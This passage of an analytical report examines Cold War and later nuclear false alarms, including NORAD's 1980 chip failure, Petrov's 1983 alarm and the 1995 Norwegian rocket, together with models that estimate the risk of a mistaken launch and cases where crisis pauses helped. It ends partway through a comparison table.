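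The chip is the best explanation but an incomplete one, because replacing zeros with 2s can produce 220 or 2,020 but not 6 or 9,000. Contractors who examined the equipment concluded that the chip was responsible, but in July Brown told Carter that NORAD had been unable to make it fail again.

### What the military repaired

The two computer failures led to different repairs. Before the November 1979 failure, NORAD had asked for a separate test computer, but its superiors had refused for lack of funds. After it, the Air Force built a test site in Colorado Springs, away from the live system, for $16 million.

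After the 3 June false alarm, NORAD first installed software to intercept the bad messages, but it failed to stop them on 6 June. NORAD then switched to a backup computer with different hardware and software, and the command posts kept voice lines open so that staff could ask one another what they were seeing. Engineers replaced the blank attack warnings with ordinary test messages, added checks that each outgoing message matched the data it was based on, and gave NORAD a display of what it was sending.

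SAC also changed the rules for its duty officer, who had been required to alert the bomber crews at any indication of an attack. Under the new rules, the officer would usually first compare NORAD's message with the data coming straight from the sensors. Some of the procedures adopted that month are still secret. Officials withheld parts of the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alerts* (1980) when they declassified it in January 2025.

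GAO thought these repairs should prevent the same computer failures from recurring. It also thought radars could again report launches that had not happened, because no design can cover every exception. In 1985, it testified that NORAD had dealt with the causes of the earlier false reports, but that false reports had continued.

### The night call to Brzezinski

The best-known story from these months is the one recounted earlier, in which Brzezinski was a minute away from calling Carter. Robert Gates, a former National Security Council official who later ran the CIA, published it in 1996 as Brzezinski had told it to him. In this version, Odom woke Brzezinski at three in the morning to report 250 Soviet missiles, then called back to say there were 2,200. Brzezinski did not wake his wife, because he assumed that everyone would soon be dead. Odom then called a third time to say other warning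 systems had detected nothing.

In 2012 the National Security Archive dated the story to 9 November 1979, but Kimball dates it to 3 June 1980. The hour and the missile numbers both fit June, when SAC's screens showed 2,020 ICBMs and 200 submarine missiles, a total of 2,220. But Gates attributed the alarm to exercise tapes, which is a garbled version of the November cause. The story therefore seems to combine at least two incidents.

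Odom's notes cast further doubt on the story that he telephoned Brzezinski three times during the June alarm. He wrote to Brzezinski afterward that he had monitored the conference call and found it "eerie", which would be a strange thing to write if he had made those calls. Odom joined such conferences at the threat assessment level, and in June that conference opened 24 minutes after the first false display, when the command posts already knew that the data were wrong. In *Missile Warning Incident*, Brzezinski (1980) told Carter what remained unexplained about the case but did not mention a call in the night.

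Odom may have made a separate call that nobody recorded, so the documents do not disprove the story. But a second-hand recollection that mixes up two incidents is weak evidence that Carter was a minute away from being told of an attack.

### Petrov's alarm, 26 September 1983

The most famous false alarm occurred on the night of 26 September 1983, when a computer at Serpukhov-15, the command centre for the Soviet Union's early-warning satellites, reported a missile launch from the United States. A few minutes later, it reported several more, and the warning changed to "missile attack". The satellites had entered formal service less than a year earlier. A commission later found that the software had misread a satellite's signal in difficult lighting.

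The first alarm apparently passed automatically through the whole chain to the General Staff. The crew at Serpukhov-15 checked the equipment and software and found nothing wrong, but operators looked at the picture from the satellite's sensor and saw no launch. The officer in charge, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, reported that the alarm was false.

Petrov said he had other reasons to doubt the warning. He thought a surprise attack was unlikely, even in a tense year. He did not believe the United States would start a nuclear war with a handful of missiles. He also knew that false alarms happened and did not yet trust the new system.

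Petrov's judgement was right, but Podvig doubts that it saved the world. In peacetime, Soviet forces physically could not carry out a launch order. Leaders first had to send a "preliminary command" to connect the links that would transmit the order. After that, the General Staff would normally wait for nuclear explosions on Soviet territory before the leaders ordered retaliation. Podvig finds no evidence that the General Staff considered acting that night, and argues that the preliminary command was the most serious step the alarm could have led to. Higher command posts would probably have recognised the alarm as false without Petrov.

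Podvig's argument is persuasive about the procedure but less certain about that night, because there are no records of what the General Staff thought. The preliminary command also mattered because it would have given a reserve command post the conditional authority to launch described earlier for Perimeter. A mistaken preliminary command would have removed one barrier to war, but war would still have required another failure.

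Soviet commanders had already seen alarms that looked worse. In January 1978, the commander of a radar site in the Far East ran a training program to impress a visiting party official without telling his superiors. Every higher command centre, including the General Staff's, received a warning of a missile attack from China. The early-warning army cancelled it about seven minutes before the supposed impact. The incident resembled the American failure of November 1979, which happened almost two years later, and it did not set off the launch procedure either.

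### The Norwegian rocket, 25 January 1995

Scientists launched a Black Brant XII rocket from Andøya in northern Norway to study the upper atmosphere. It flew toward the North Pole and climbed to about 1,500 km, which brought it into view of the Russian early-warning radar near Olenegorsk. It was much larger than any rocket previously launched from the site. Norway had announced the launch in advance, but the notice probably did not reach the radar's operators.

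By all indications, the radar generated an alarm, and news of the launch reached at least one command centre in Moscow. Yeltsin claimed the following day that he had activated his nuclear terminal, the Russian equivalent of the American nuclear football, but Podvig thinks he probably had not. No disinterested source with knowledge of the system has confirmed Yeltsin's claim, and there is some evidence that officials demonstrated the terminal to him the day after the launch.

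The Russian news agency Interfax added to the confusion by reporting that missile defences had shot the rocket down. Russia had no such defences in the region, and Interfax withdrew the story about an hour later. Podvig does not say how long the alarm lasted or what ended it. The leaders may have spoken over the emergency network, but no account describes them sending the preliminary command. Norway later changed how it announces launches.

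Podvig thinks Russian procedures probably still resemble the Soviet ones, although the published doctrine has changed. Since 2020, Russia has reserved the right to use nuclear weapons if it has reliable data that ballistic missiles are heading for Russia or its allies. A 2024 revision added massive launches of aircraft and other air and space weapons. Podvig notes that Russia may intend these statements mainly to make an attacker less certain. But if Russia now relies more on early warning, the reassuring account of 1983 and 1995 is a weaker guide to what would happen today.

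### What exposed the errors

The table shows which checks helped in the five best-documented alarms. A dash means the accounts do not credit the check. The table leaves out the Norwegian rocket because the accounts of it are too vague.

| Alarm | No confirmation from other sensors | Command posts compared displays | Implausible pattern | More time to watch | Political context |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
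| Mount Hebo, 1979 | Yes | – | – | Yes | – |
| Test data, 1979 | Yes | Yes | – | – | – |
| Kuril launches, 1980 | – | – | – | Yes | – |
| Failed chip, 1980 | Yes | Yes | Yes | – | – |
| Petrov's alarm, 1983 | – | – | Yes | – | Yes |

Marsh described calls to the radar sites as part of the standard check, but they do not appear as the decisive step in any of these cases. At Mount Hebo, such a call would have helped little if the operators could see the same track on their own screens. The table omits Petrov's most direct evidence, the satellite picture, because it came from the same satellite as the alarm and not from a second sensor. It could therefore expose a mistake in the software but not a fault in the sensor itself.

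A machine could easily perform the first two checks. In November 1979 and June 1980, a program that compared NORAD's messages with the direct sensor data could have found the mismatch within seconds. It might have done better than the people at SAC, who sent crews to their bombers while their own boards showed no sensor indications. But the program would have to run separately from the system it checked. The voice lines were useful in June 1980 because they bypassed the faulty computer.

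Software can also recognise an implausible pattern if its designers anticipate it. A rule based on Petrov's reasoning would treat a report of only a few missiles as probably false. An enemy who learned of the rule could exploit it by starting with a few missiles aimed at command posts. The rule would also have made the November 1979 alarm more convincing, because the simulated attack was huge.

A machine can check a warning by waiting to see whether the predicted impact happens, but this works only if nobody has already fired. The check therefore depends more on launch policy than on the machine. Neither a system that must respond before impact nor a president who feels bound by the same deadline can use it.

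Political context is the hardest factor to automate. A program could take in news and diplomatic reports, but somebody would have to decide how much weight to give a calm week when a satellite reports missiles. Petrov also distrusted the warning system even though it had just passed its own checks. A program could discount sensor reports based on the sensors' past error rate, but a new system has little data for estimating that rate. In 1995, a program could have matched the radar track with Norway's announcement only if somebody had given it the announcement.

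### Whether the safeguards worked or luck helped

Brown found the alarm of November 1979 quite reassuring because people had overruled a computer within minutes, using independent data, and no nuclear forces had moved. Hart and Goldwater came to a similar conclusion about June 1980, writing that "in a real sense the total system worked properly". Bartholomew (1980), in the State Department memo *False Alarm on Soviet Missile Attack*, compared the computer to a burglar alarm, which could alert people but had no direct role in a decision to retaliate. The record supports their main point, since none of these alarms led to a missile attack conference.

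Marshall Shulman, a senior State Department adviser, wrote in 1979 that false alerts were not rare and that complacency about them disturbed him. That autumn, Odom concluded that the warning systems were "just not good enough" to justify launching ICBMs under attack, according to the National Security Archive. Brown became more worried in June 1980 because he could not blame a repeated equipment failure on a careless test. He told Carter that he considered the situation "very serious".

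The political scientist Scott Sagan later argued that officers might have launched the bombers or gone further if real Soviet missile tests had coincided with the false data, or if a confrontation had been under way. The missile-test example is strong. The staff rejected the simulated attack because the sensors had detected nothing, and a real launch at the same moment would have weakened that evidence.

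It is less clear that calm conditions explain the good outcomes. Relations were poor in June 1980, after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, and the autumn of 1983 was one of the tensest periods of the Cold War. False warnings during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, some involving NORAD, also did not lead to a launch. But the United States built its option to launch under attack years later, so that crisis did not test how people would act with that option and only minutes to use it. In the later cases, the United States and the Soviet Union were not fighting each other, and officers could reasonably start by assuming that an attack was unlikely.

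Distrust of the equipment also protected both sides. Podvig lists the low reliability of Soviet warning systems among the reasons that operators dismissed false alarms. But people who expect false alarms may also dismiss a real attack. Brown warned Carter about this in June 1980, and Hart and Goldwater wondered whether the command posts could have recognised a real attack if an enemy had first fed them erroneous data. More reliable equipment would produce fewer false alarms and reduce the danger of dismissing a real attack, but operators would have less reason to doubt the remaining false alarms.

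## How likely a false alarm is to end in a launch

No known false alarm has led to a launch, so analysts have to estimate the risk with models based on how often alarms occur, how long they last and how likely a leader is to act on one. One model estimates that, in peacetime, a policy of waiting for two kinds of sensor to confirm an attack would lead to a mistaken launch less than once in 19,000 years on average. Another model, which includes crises and covers Russia as well as the United States, puts the average risk at about once in 50 years. The estimates differ mostly because the models count different events as alarms and make different assumptions about crises.

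### What NORAD counted

The main models use the same figures, which NORAD released in the 1980s and Marsh set out by year.

| Year | Routine conferences | Conferences on possible threats | Threat assessment conferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1977 | 1,567 | 43 | 0 |
| 1978 | 1,009 | 70 | 2 |
| 1979 | 1,544 | 78 | 2 |
| 1980 | 3,815 | 149 | 2 |
| 1981 | 2,851 | 186 | 0 |
| 1982 | 3,716 | 218 | 0 |
| 1983 | 3,294 | 255 | 0 |
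| Total | 17,796 | 999 | 6 |

Routine conferences and conferences on possible threats were both missile display conferences, the lowest level of emergency call. Hart and Goldwater explained that staff held routine conferences when a sensor detected something that was neither threatening nor ambiguous, or when a change to a sensor's position or settings might produce odd readings. By 1983 staff were holding about nine routine conferences a day.

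Writers on accidental war often repeat that American warning systems produced 20,784 false indications of attack from 1977 to 1984, and that more than 5 percent were serious enough for a second look. The 20,784 figure is almost certainly the total number of routine conferences. There were 17,796 of these through 1983, which would leave 2,988 for 1984, in line with earlier years. The 999 conferences on possible threats also equal 5.6 percent of the 17,796 routine ones. If the figure does count routine conferences, it is genuine but misdescribed, because most of those events never looked like an attack.

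Conferences on possible threats rose sixfold in six years. Marsh attributed the rise to new sensors that were more sensitive and needed testing, more Soviet missile tests, and a change in the Joint Chiefs' criteria for calling a conference. He did not think the system was getting worse. Soviet tests cannot account for all the conferences, though, since NORAD held 149 in 1980, when the Soviet Union was conducting only 50 to 60 tests a year.

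The count of six threat assessment conferences is probably too low. In *Daily Report Item*, Odom (1978) told Brzezinski that a computer error at a radar in North Dakota had caused a seven-minute conference on 21 June 1978. He called it the third that year, but NORAD's figures show only two for all of 1978. The Harvard Crimson's *How Likely Is Accidental Nuclear War?* lists five for the 18 months to June 1980, while the senators counted four. The extra one is probably the alarm of 6 June 1980, which a White House memo places below the level of a threat assessment conference.

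The zero counts for threat assessment conferences after 1980 may partly reflect a change in procedure. Marsh notes that by 1985 NORAD's commander would probably stop the process if the sensor site could not confirm a launch. An alarm that led to a conference in 1979 might therefore not have led to one in 1983.

### Marsh's estimate for peacetime

Marsh counts a false alarm only if the system detects a launch and wrongly labels it a threat, and NORAD calls a threat assessment conference before anyone has confirmed the threat. She divides six such alarms by six years to get one a year, but the figures cover seven years, which would lower the rate slightly.

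If the president were willing to launch on a warning from only one kind of sensor, a single false alarm could be enough, and the expected time until a mistaken launch would be at least one year. Marsh calls this a lower bound because the alarm would have to last long enough, without confirmation, to persuade the president.

If the president insists on two kinds of sensor, two false alarms have to coincide. Marsh assumes that alarms follow a Poisson process, which means that they occur independently of one another at a constant average rate. In her ICBM case, the alarms must overlap by at least three minutes, the time she allows for carrying out a launch order. With a flight of 30 minutes, the second alarm must therefore begin within 27 minutes of the first. A year has 525,600 minutes, so the chance of this after any given alarm is

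27 / 525,600 ≈ 0.000051

At one alarm a year, such a coincidence would occur about once in 19,467 years. For a submarine-launched missile, the window is only nine minutes, so the coincidence would occur about once in 58,400 years.

At other alarm rates, the expected wait in years is approximately

T = 1 / (λ²w)

where λ is the number of alarms a year and w is the window as a fraction of a year. The rate is squared because more frequent alarms provide more chances for a coincidence to start and also make it likelier that another alarm follows in time.

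| Alarms a year | Source of the rate | Expected wait for two within 27 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.86 | Six alarms in seven years | About 26,500 years |
| 1 | Marsh | About 19,467 years |
| 10 | Invented | About 195 years |
| 255 | Conferences on possible threats in 1983 | Between three and four months |

The last row only illustrates how sensitive the result is. Conferences on possible threats included real test launches and other harmless events, and staff usually settled them within minutes. If their timing was random, then based on the yearly counts, about nine pairs would have begun within 27 minutes of each other between 1977 and 1983. None led to a missile attack conference. To look like a confirmed attack, two alarms must also come from different kinds of sensor and roughly agree on where the missiles came from and where they will land.

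Marsh left out both of those conditions, so 19,467 years is too short on her own assumptions. If each kind of sensor produced half the alarms, counting only pairs of alarms from different kinds of sensor would double that figure. But her calculation also leaves out sabotage and applies only to peacetime. Within those limits, she concluded that a country that required two kinds of sensor would "probably never" launch by mistake.

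### A month of crisis

Wallace, Crissey and Sennott (1986), in *Accidental Nuclear War*, examined a long crisis instead. They thought both superpowers would feel forced to adopt launch on warning, because waiting for more evidence would leave almost no time to decide. On that assumption, they used NORAD's data to estimate about a 50 percent chance of a false alarm severe enough to trigger an attack during such a crisis. The estimate does not account for how likely such a crisis is.

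The estimate depends on which conferences count as false alarms. Marsh criticised an earlier model by Sennott and Crissey for counting every conference on a possible threat as one. Sennott and Crissey also assumed automatic retaliation if staff failed to resolve a conference before the deadline. At Marsh's rate of one false alarm a year, one country has only about an 8 percent chance of at least one during a 30-day crisis. At the 1983 rate of conferences on possible threats, there would be about 21 in the same period, and any that lasted too long could become dangerous.

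Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013), in *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War*, adopted a formula from this earlier work for the chance that an alarm outlasts the decision time:

P = e^(−d/y)

Here d is the decision time and y is the average time staff need to resolve an alarm. Barrett and colleagues consider 3.5 minutes the most likely value of y. That value and the NORAD rates together give a rough picture of a 30-day crisis for one country.

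| Decision time | Chance of an unresolved alarm at the 1977 rate | Chance at the 1983 rate |
|---|---|---|
| 7 minutes | 38 percent | 94 percent |
| 12 minutes | 11 percent | 49 percent |
| 20 minutes | 1 percent | 7 percent |

With a decision time of 12 minutes, the formula gives a result close to the 50 percent that Wallace and colleagues found, although their calculation may have used different inputs. In this formula, adding about six minutes of decision time reduces the number of unresolved alarms as much as cutting the alarm rate to a sixth. With a submarine-launched missile, the decision time may be close to zero, and nearly every alarm would last longer than that.

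The formula probably underestimates how often alarms last a long time. With an average duration of 3.5 minutes, only about one alarm in 3,000 would last at least 28 minutes. NORAD took 28 minutes to issue its formal "no" on 3 June 1980, although it had privately judged the data false at minute 15. Barrett and colleagues say they lacked the data to check the formula.

### A fault tree for calm and crisis

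Barrett and colleagues estimated the yearly chance that the United States or Russia would launch because of a false alarm. They used a fault tree, a diagram of the combinations of failures that could cause an accident. In calm times, a mistaken launch happens only if staff call a threat assessment conference, they then promote it to a missile attack conference, and the leader decides to fire. In a crisis, a missile display conference that staff cannot resolve before the deadline could also reach the leader.

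The model also includes a nuclear terrorist attack that one country mistakes for a strike by the other, but this adds little to its estimate. Many of the inputs are uncertain, so Barrett and colleagues gave each a range and ran the model 10,000 times with values drawn from those ranges.

| Input | Values | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a US-Russian crisis in a year | 0 to 6 percent, most likely 2 | One to three crises in 50 years |
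| Length of a crisis | 13 to 30 days | Cuban missile crisis |
| Threat assessment conferences per country each year | 0 or 2 | NORAD, 1977 to 1983 |
| Conferences on possible threats per country each year | 43 to 255 | NORAD, 1977 to 1983 |
| Average time to resolve a missile display conference | 1 to 6 minutes | Wallace and colleagues, Sennott |
| US decision time, ICBM attack, two kinds of sensor | 8 to 22.5 minutes | Wallace and colleagues |
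| Russian decision time, ICBM attack, two kinds of sensor | 2 to 20 minutes | Wallace and colleagues |
| US decision time, SLBM attack, two kinds of sensor | 0 to 2.5 minutes | Wallace and colleagues |
| Russian decision time, SLBM attack | 0 to 1 minute | Wallace and colleagues |
| Chance that the leader fires in calm times | 0 to 100 percent, average 33 | The Norwegian rocket of 1995 |
| Chance that the leader fires in a crisis | 0 to 100 percent, average 50 | No known cases |

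If a country acts on a warning from only one kind of sensor, its leaders can start deciding sooner. In the model, this raises the decision time for an ICBM attack to between 15 and 25.5 minutes for the United States and between 9 and 23 minutes for Russia. Barrett and colleagues assume that both countries switch to relying on one kind of sensor in a crisis.

They ran the model under two assumptions about calm times.

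| Assumption | Mean yearly chance | Median | 90 percent range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaders might fire in calm times or in a crisis | 2 percent | 0.9 percent | 0.02 to 7 percent |
| Leaders would fire only in a crisis | 1 percent | 0.3 percent | 0.001 to 5 percent |

The mean of 2 percent a year corresponds to one mistaken launch in 50 years, but the range runs from about one in 14 years to one in 5,000 years. The means are higher than the medians because a minority of runs produced very high risks.

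Crises account for about half of the 2 percent, or 1 percent. With the model's average inputs, crises take up only about 14 hours a year, counting the many years with none, so an hour of crisis is several hundred times as dangerous in the model as an hour of calm. Dividing the 1 percent by the average yearly chance of a crisis gives a roughly 40 percent chance that a crisis would end in a mistaken launch. This figure is very approximate because the published numbers are rounded, but it is roughly in line with the estimate by Wallace and colleagues. The models' estimates for a crisis are therefore closer to each other than their headline figures are.

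The other half of the risk, from calm times, depends little on the warning systems. Barrett and colleagues estimate the chance that a threat assessment conference is promoted to a missile attack conference from the number that passed without promotion. After n such conferences, their formula gives an average chance of 1/(n + 2) for the next. More alarms therefore mean a lower estimated chance that each one is promoted, which nearly cancels the effect of their greater number. Over the 37 years they consider, the estimated rate is roughly one promotion in 37 years, whatever the alarm rate. Multiplying by the one-in-three chance that a leader fires gives 0.9 percent a year, close to the model's calm-time risk.

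Barrett and colleagues noticed the effect when they lowered the alarm rates and the risk did not fall in proportion. The calm-time estimate therefore depends mainly on how many years have passed without a missile attack conference and on a guess about leaders. Better sensors would barely change the estimate, even if they made the world much safer.

The model is more useful for comparing remedies. Keeping missile submarines far from the other country's coast would lengthen the decision time. The median risk would fall from 0.9 to 0.5 percent a year if one country did this credibly, and to 0.3 percent if both did. Taking forces off alert half the time would lower the risk to 0.7 percent if one country did so and 0.5 percent if both did. Moving the submarines would lower the risk more, but each country would need some way to verify where the other's submarines were. Part-time alert, which Podvig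 proposed, would require that an adversary not be able to tell when the forces are off alert.

Other methods have produced similar numbers for nuclear war by any route. Barrett and colleagues cite Martin Hellman's estimate of about 1 percent a year. *What Are the Odds?* (Lundgren 2018) put the chance of nuclear war over the previous 66 years at more than 50 percent, or at least 1 percent a year. Lundgren's figure also covers crises that escalate deliberately and conventional wars that turn nuclear. These estimates therefore do not confirm the figure for false alarms, which should be only part of the total. *A Model for the Probability of Nuclear War* (Baum, de Neufville and Barrett) distinguishes 14 ways a nuclear war could start, several involving false alarms.

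### Faults that fool both kinds of sensor

Marsh's long wait depends on the sensors failing independently. Suppose that a small share β of false alarms has a common cause, a single fault that makes both kinds of sensor appear to show the same attack. The expected wait then becomes

T = 1 / (λ²w + βλ)

| Share of alarms with a common cause | Expected wait at one alarm a year |
|---|---|
| None | About 19,467 years |
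| 1 in 10,000 | About 6,600 years |
| 1 in 1,000 | About 950 years |
| 1 in 100 | About 100 years |

Even a very rare common cause therefore matters more than all the coincidences Marsh calculated. The historical record is too short to show how rare such causes are. According to Marsh, none of the six alarms in NORAD's figures was confirmed. But if 39 percent of alarms had a common cause, there would still be about a 5 percent chance of seeing none in six.

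Such a fault is most likely to occur in the equipment that combines and sends the data. The chip that failed in June 1980 was in this kind of equipment. NORAD officials told Hart and Goldwater that computer or communications equipment might transmit false information two or three times a year. Nobody had kept records of these incidents before June 1980.

Displays fed directly by the sensors exposed that fault, which is good evidence that the separation worked. PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* describes four serious incidents. In three of them, officers rejected the warning because satellites showed no mass attack.

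But the separation was incomplete. As Hart and Goldwater described the system in 1980, the satellites and the newest radars for detecting submarine-launched missiles sent their data directly to all four command posts. The radars that would confirm an ICBM attack sent their data only to NORAD, which passed on the results. A fault at NORAD could have created a false radar confirmation that the other command posts could not check against a separate radar display. They could still have compared it with the satellite data, so this fault alone would not have produced a convincing attack on every screen.

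### When one sensor is enough

The rule requiring two kinds of sensor may also weaken in a crisis. According to Blair's 1993 account, quoted by Barrett and colleagues, NORAD gave equal weight to satellites, radars and strategic intelligence, meaning information about whether an adversary was likely to attack. Positive signs from any two were enough for high confidence. In a severe crisis, intelligence might already provide one positive sign, so a false alarm from a single sensor could be enough to produce high confidence.

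Blair also reported that NORAD worried about sabotage and jamming, so in a nuclear crisis it was prepared to treat the unexplained loss of a sensor as a sign of attack. A broken radar would then add to the evidence of an attack. Barrett and colleagues found that Russian procedures might similarly allow an attack warning based on radar alone, though with stricter criteria and longer tracking.

If these rules apply, the 19,467-year estimate does not cover a crisis, and Marsh's calculation for a single unconfirmed alarm is the relevant one. Nobody outside the two governments knows whether their current procedures follow such rules.

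The models also assume that false alarms are no more common in a crisis than at other times. False alarms could become more common if forces moved around, an adversary jammed radars or operators lowered their thresholds. There could also be fewer if both countries stopped test launches to avoid misunderstandings.

### Whether the leader would fire

Even a convincing false alarm causes a launch only if the leader decides to act on it. In Bereanu's model, a false alarm in one of the two superpowers' warning and launch systems automatically set off the others, and Marsh criticised the model for ignoring the leader's decision. But her own figures also leave out the probability that the president would fire, so they describe only how often the president might face the choice.

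Barrett and colleagues do estimate the chance that a leader would fire, but they had almost nothing to base it on. For calm times, they treat the Norwegian rocket of 1995 as the only occasion on which a leader considered firing and decided not to. Starting from complete ignorance and adding that single case gives an average chance of one in three. Podvig's doubts about the case matter because without it the formula gives one in two. If the case is dropped because the incident was less serious than it seemed, the estimated chance that a leader would fire goes up, which is a strange result.

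A lower figure is easy to defend, since former commanders expect that a president would ride out an apparent attack, especially in calm times. If the chance of a launch after a false alarm were one in 100, the calm-time risk would fall from 0.9 percent a year to about 0.03 percent, or once in roughly 3,700 years. The same reduction is harder to justify for a crisis. According to a paper from RAND, an American research organisation, it is generally assumed that leaders may be more willing to launch when tension is high. This assumption is plausible, but nobody has been able to measure the effect.

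### Data that could settle the dispute

The absence of a mistaken launch rules out only the highest estimates of the yearly risk. Barrett and colleagues calculate that 37 years without one rule out a yearly risk above 8 percent, with 95 percent confidence. Extending the period to 2026 lowers that limit only to about 6 percent. If the risk had been 2 percent every year since 1975, the chance of reaching 2026 without a mistaken launch would still have been about 36 percent. A record with no such launch is therefore less than three times as likely under Marsh's very low figure as under 2 percent.

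Hellman, in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, argues that even an estimate accurate to within a factor of ten might improve the debate, because the range of possible failure rates is so wide. Records of alarms could do more to narrow it than further years without a launch. The most useful ones would show:

- how many alarms have reached each level since 1984, under a definition that stays the same when procedures change;
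- which sensors, computers and links contributed to each alarm, and whether a second kind of sensor ever appeared to confirm it;
- how long each alarm lasted, with separate times for the operators' private judgement and the formal assessment;
- whether one kind of sensor, or the loss of a sensor, is enough for high confidence in a crisis.

Barrett and colleagues report that NORAD has chosen not to release its alarm rates since the mid-1980s. Some of the information probably exists, because the Nautilus Institute (2026) reports that the STRATCOM instruction on missile warning refers to performance standards and that one office plays a key part in ensuring the system meets them. Independent reviewers with security clearance could analyse the records without publishing details that would help an attacker.

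No one could estimate the combined risk without the same information from Russia. Barrett and colleagues had to assume that Russian systems worked much like the American ones and produced alarms at the same rate. Their model does not cover China, which has since moved toward launch on warning.

Alarm records would not show what a leader would do. Records of exercises in which presidents or their stand-ins faced uncertain warnings might help, especially if the participants did not know in advance whether the scenario involved a real attack. But Carter's 1977 rehearsal provides little evidence of how a president would treat a warning that might be false, because it assumed the attack was real.

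## Pauses and cooling-off periods in a crisis

A false alarm can be dangerous even if nobody launches. In June 1980, Strategic Air Command bomber crews started their engines after a faulty chip caused a false warning. If this had happened during a crisis, Soviet officers might have mistaken the engine starts for preparations to attack and put their own forces on alert. Officials in Washington would then have seen the Soviet alert as confirmation of the false warning.

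A cooling-off period is a deliberate delay between a warning or provocation and the next military step. Officials use it to check facts and communicate, hoping to stop a cycle in which each side's reaction provokes the other.

### How one alert leads to another

The feedback depends on an error in reasoning. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a government puts the chance of an imminent attack at 1 in 1,000, and thinks its rival is ten times as likely to raise its alert level if it plans to attack as if it does not. The first alert raises the estimate to about 1 percent, the second to 9 percent and the third to 50 percent. This calculation is wrong if the rival is only responding to the government's own precautions, because it would then raise its alert level whether or not it planned to attack. In that case, even three alerts should leave the estimate at 1 in 1,000.

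Each round also leaves less time for the next decision. Aircraft that normally need hours of preparation can take off within 30 minutes once crews have armed them, so the other side has to plan for an attack that could begin in half an hour.

What the forces do during a pause matters as much as its length. In the fault-tree model described earlier, crises are far more dangerous than calm periods, so a week's delay with both sides on high alert could increase the risk.

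### Cuba, October 1962

On 16 October 1962, President John F. Kennedy learned that a reconnaissance aircraft had photographed Soviet missile sites in Cuba. Six days later, on 22 October, he made his first public move by announcing a naval blockade. On 28 October, after another six days, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev agreed to remove the missiles. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) puts the recorded deliberations of Kennedy's advisers, known as the Executive Committee, at 43 hours.

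Kennedy had the first six days to deliberate mainly because Khrushchev did not know about the photographs. Work on the sites was also unfinished, so Kennedy did not have to respond immediately. In a television interview that December, he said his government would probably have chosen less prudently if it had needed to act in the first 24 hours. The blockade then gave Khrushchev time to decide too, because ships take days to arrive and can turn back.

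Kennedy also paused at the most dangerous moment. On 27 October, a Soviet missile shot down an American U-2 reconnaissance aircraft over Cuba and killed its pilot. His advisers had agreed days earlier to answer such an attack by bombing the site responsible, but Kennedy held off, and Khrushchev gave way the next morning.

*Addressing Future Nuclear Crisis Scenarios in South Asia through a Responsibility-Based Approach* (Wheeler, Sooi and colleagues, 2026) draws on James Blight's psychological study of the crisis. Blight argues that leaders on both sides began to cooperate when they feared losing control of events more than they feared each other. If so, the delay helped by giving them time to reach that point. But they reached it only when the danger was near its peak, so the crisis is a poor model to copy.

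### Able Archer, November 1983

Able Archer was an annual NATO exercise that rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons. In 1983, the Soviet air force responded to it with a real alert. Perroots (1989), in *End of Tour Report Addendum*, described how he learned of the alert as head of intelligence for US air forces in Europe.

By the evening of 2 November, Soviet fighter-bomber divisions in East Germany were on heightened alert. Each regiment had orders to arm one squadron and keep it ready to take off within 30 minutes. If the order applied throughout the Soviet forces there, it covered at least 108 aircraft. The National Security Agency reported the alert about 50 hours later, and Perroots read the report on the morning of 5 November.

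General Billy Minter, who commanded the US air forces in Europe, asked whether to raise their real alert level. Perroots advised him to keep watching because there was too little evidence to justify raising it. The exercise ended on 11 November without a clash.

Minter had time because no missile was in the air and the Soviet alert did not have to be answered by a deadline. But Perroots did not know that the Soviet air army in Poland had also gone on alert and prepared for the immediate use of nuclear weapons, which a second intelligence report revealed on 2 December. Western analysts also took a week to notice that Soviet units had stopped routine flying, because a weekend and a Soviet holiday could explain the quiet. Perroots later wrote that if he had known all this, "I am uncertain what advice I would have given".

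An American alert could have been especially provocative. The exercise had already reached a simulated stage called State Orange, and bases were practising how to prepare combat aircraft. According to Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer who spied for Britain, analysts in Moscow expected a real attack to begin from that stage.

Historians still disagree about how frightened Soviet leaders were. Two American intelligence estimates in 1984 found that Soviet leaders did not perceive a real danger of imminent war, according to Jones and Hoffman's *Newly Released Documents Shed Light on 1983 Nuclear War Scare with Soviets*. In 1990, the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board criticised those estimates for giving too little weight to the possibility that the fear was genuine. It also concluded that the officers had reduced the risk by doing nothing, but had done so "out of instinct, not informed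 guidance", according to The World's *Declassified document casts a new light on Soviet war scare in 1983*. The board had no access to original Soviet documents.

The air alert itself is well documented, and Perroots's advice was sound whether Soviet leaders were frightened or bluffing. An American alert would have increased any fear they had and gained little if they were bluffing.

### Pakistan, March 2022

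On the evening of 9 March 2022, an Indian air force unit accidentally fired a BrahMos, a supersonic cruise missile, into Pakistan. The Federation of American Scientists' *Flying Under The Radar* (2022) reports the times given by Pakistani officials. Pakistan's air force detected the missile at 18:43:43, when it was 104 km inside India. The missile crossed the border at 18:46:45 and crashed near the town of Mian Channu at 18:50:29. Pakistan therefore had about three minutes of warning before the missile entered its airspace, and less than four more minutes before it crashed. The missile was unarmed and injured nobody.

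Pakistan did not try to shoot down the Indian missile, and officials explained that different rules apply in peacetime. Bloomberg's *Errant Indian Missile Nearly Led to Pakistan Retaliatory Strike* (2022) reports, citing unnamed sources, that Pakistan prepared to fire a similar missile at India but held back because its first assessment suggested something was wrong.

Pakistan could intercept the missile only during its flight, but had much longer to decide whether to retaliate, because a single conventional cruise missile could not destroy Pakistan's ability to respond later. At a briefing the next day, the military spokesman said that Pakistan would wait for India's explanation (Dawn, 2022). Pakistani bases reportedly stayed on high alert until 14 March.

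India made little use of this time. It did not call Pakistan on the military hotline, and Kimball (2022) notes in *India Accidentally Fires Missile Into Pakistan* that it took 48 hours to confirm the accident. Bloomberg's sources said that Indian officers shut down their missile systems to prevent another launch, which could have reassured Pakistan if India had told it.

Luck also helped. Pakistani officials said that the missile flew at 40,000 feet and that airliners in the area were flying between 35,000 and 42,000 feet. If it had hit an airliner, Pakistani leaders would have found it much harder to wait.

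| Case | Time available | Where it came from |
|---|---|---|
| Cuba, 1962 | Six days before the first public move, 12 before the settlement | Secrecy, unfinished missile sites and a slow blockade |
| Able Archer, 1983 | About six days from Perroots's first report to the end of the exercise | No missile in the air and no deadline for a response |
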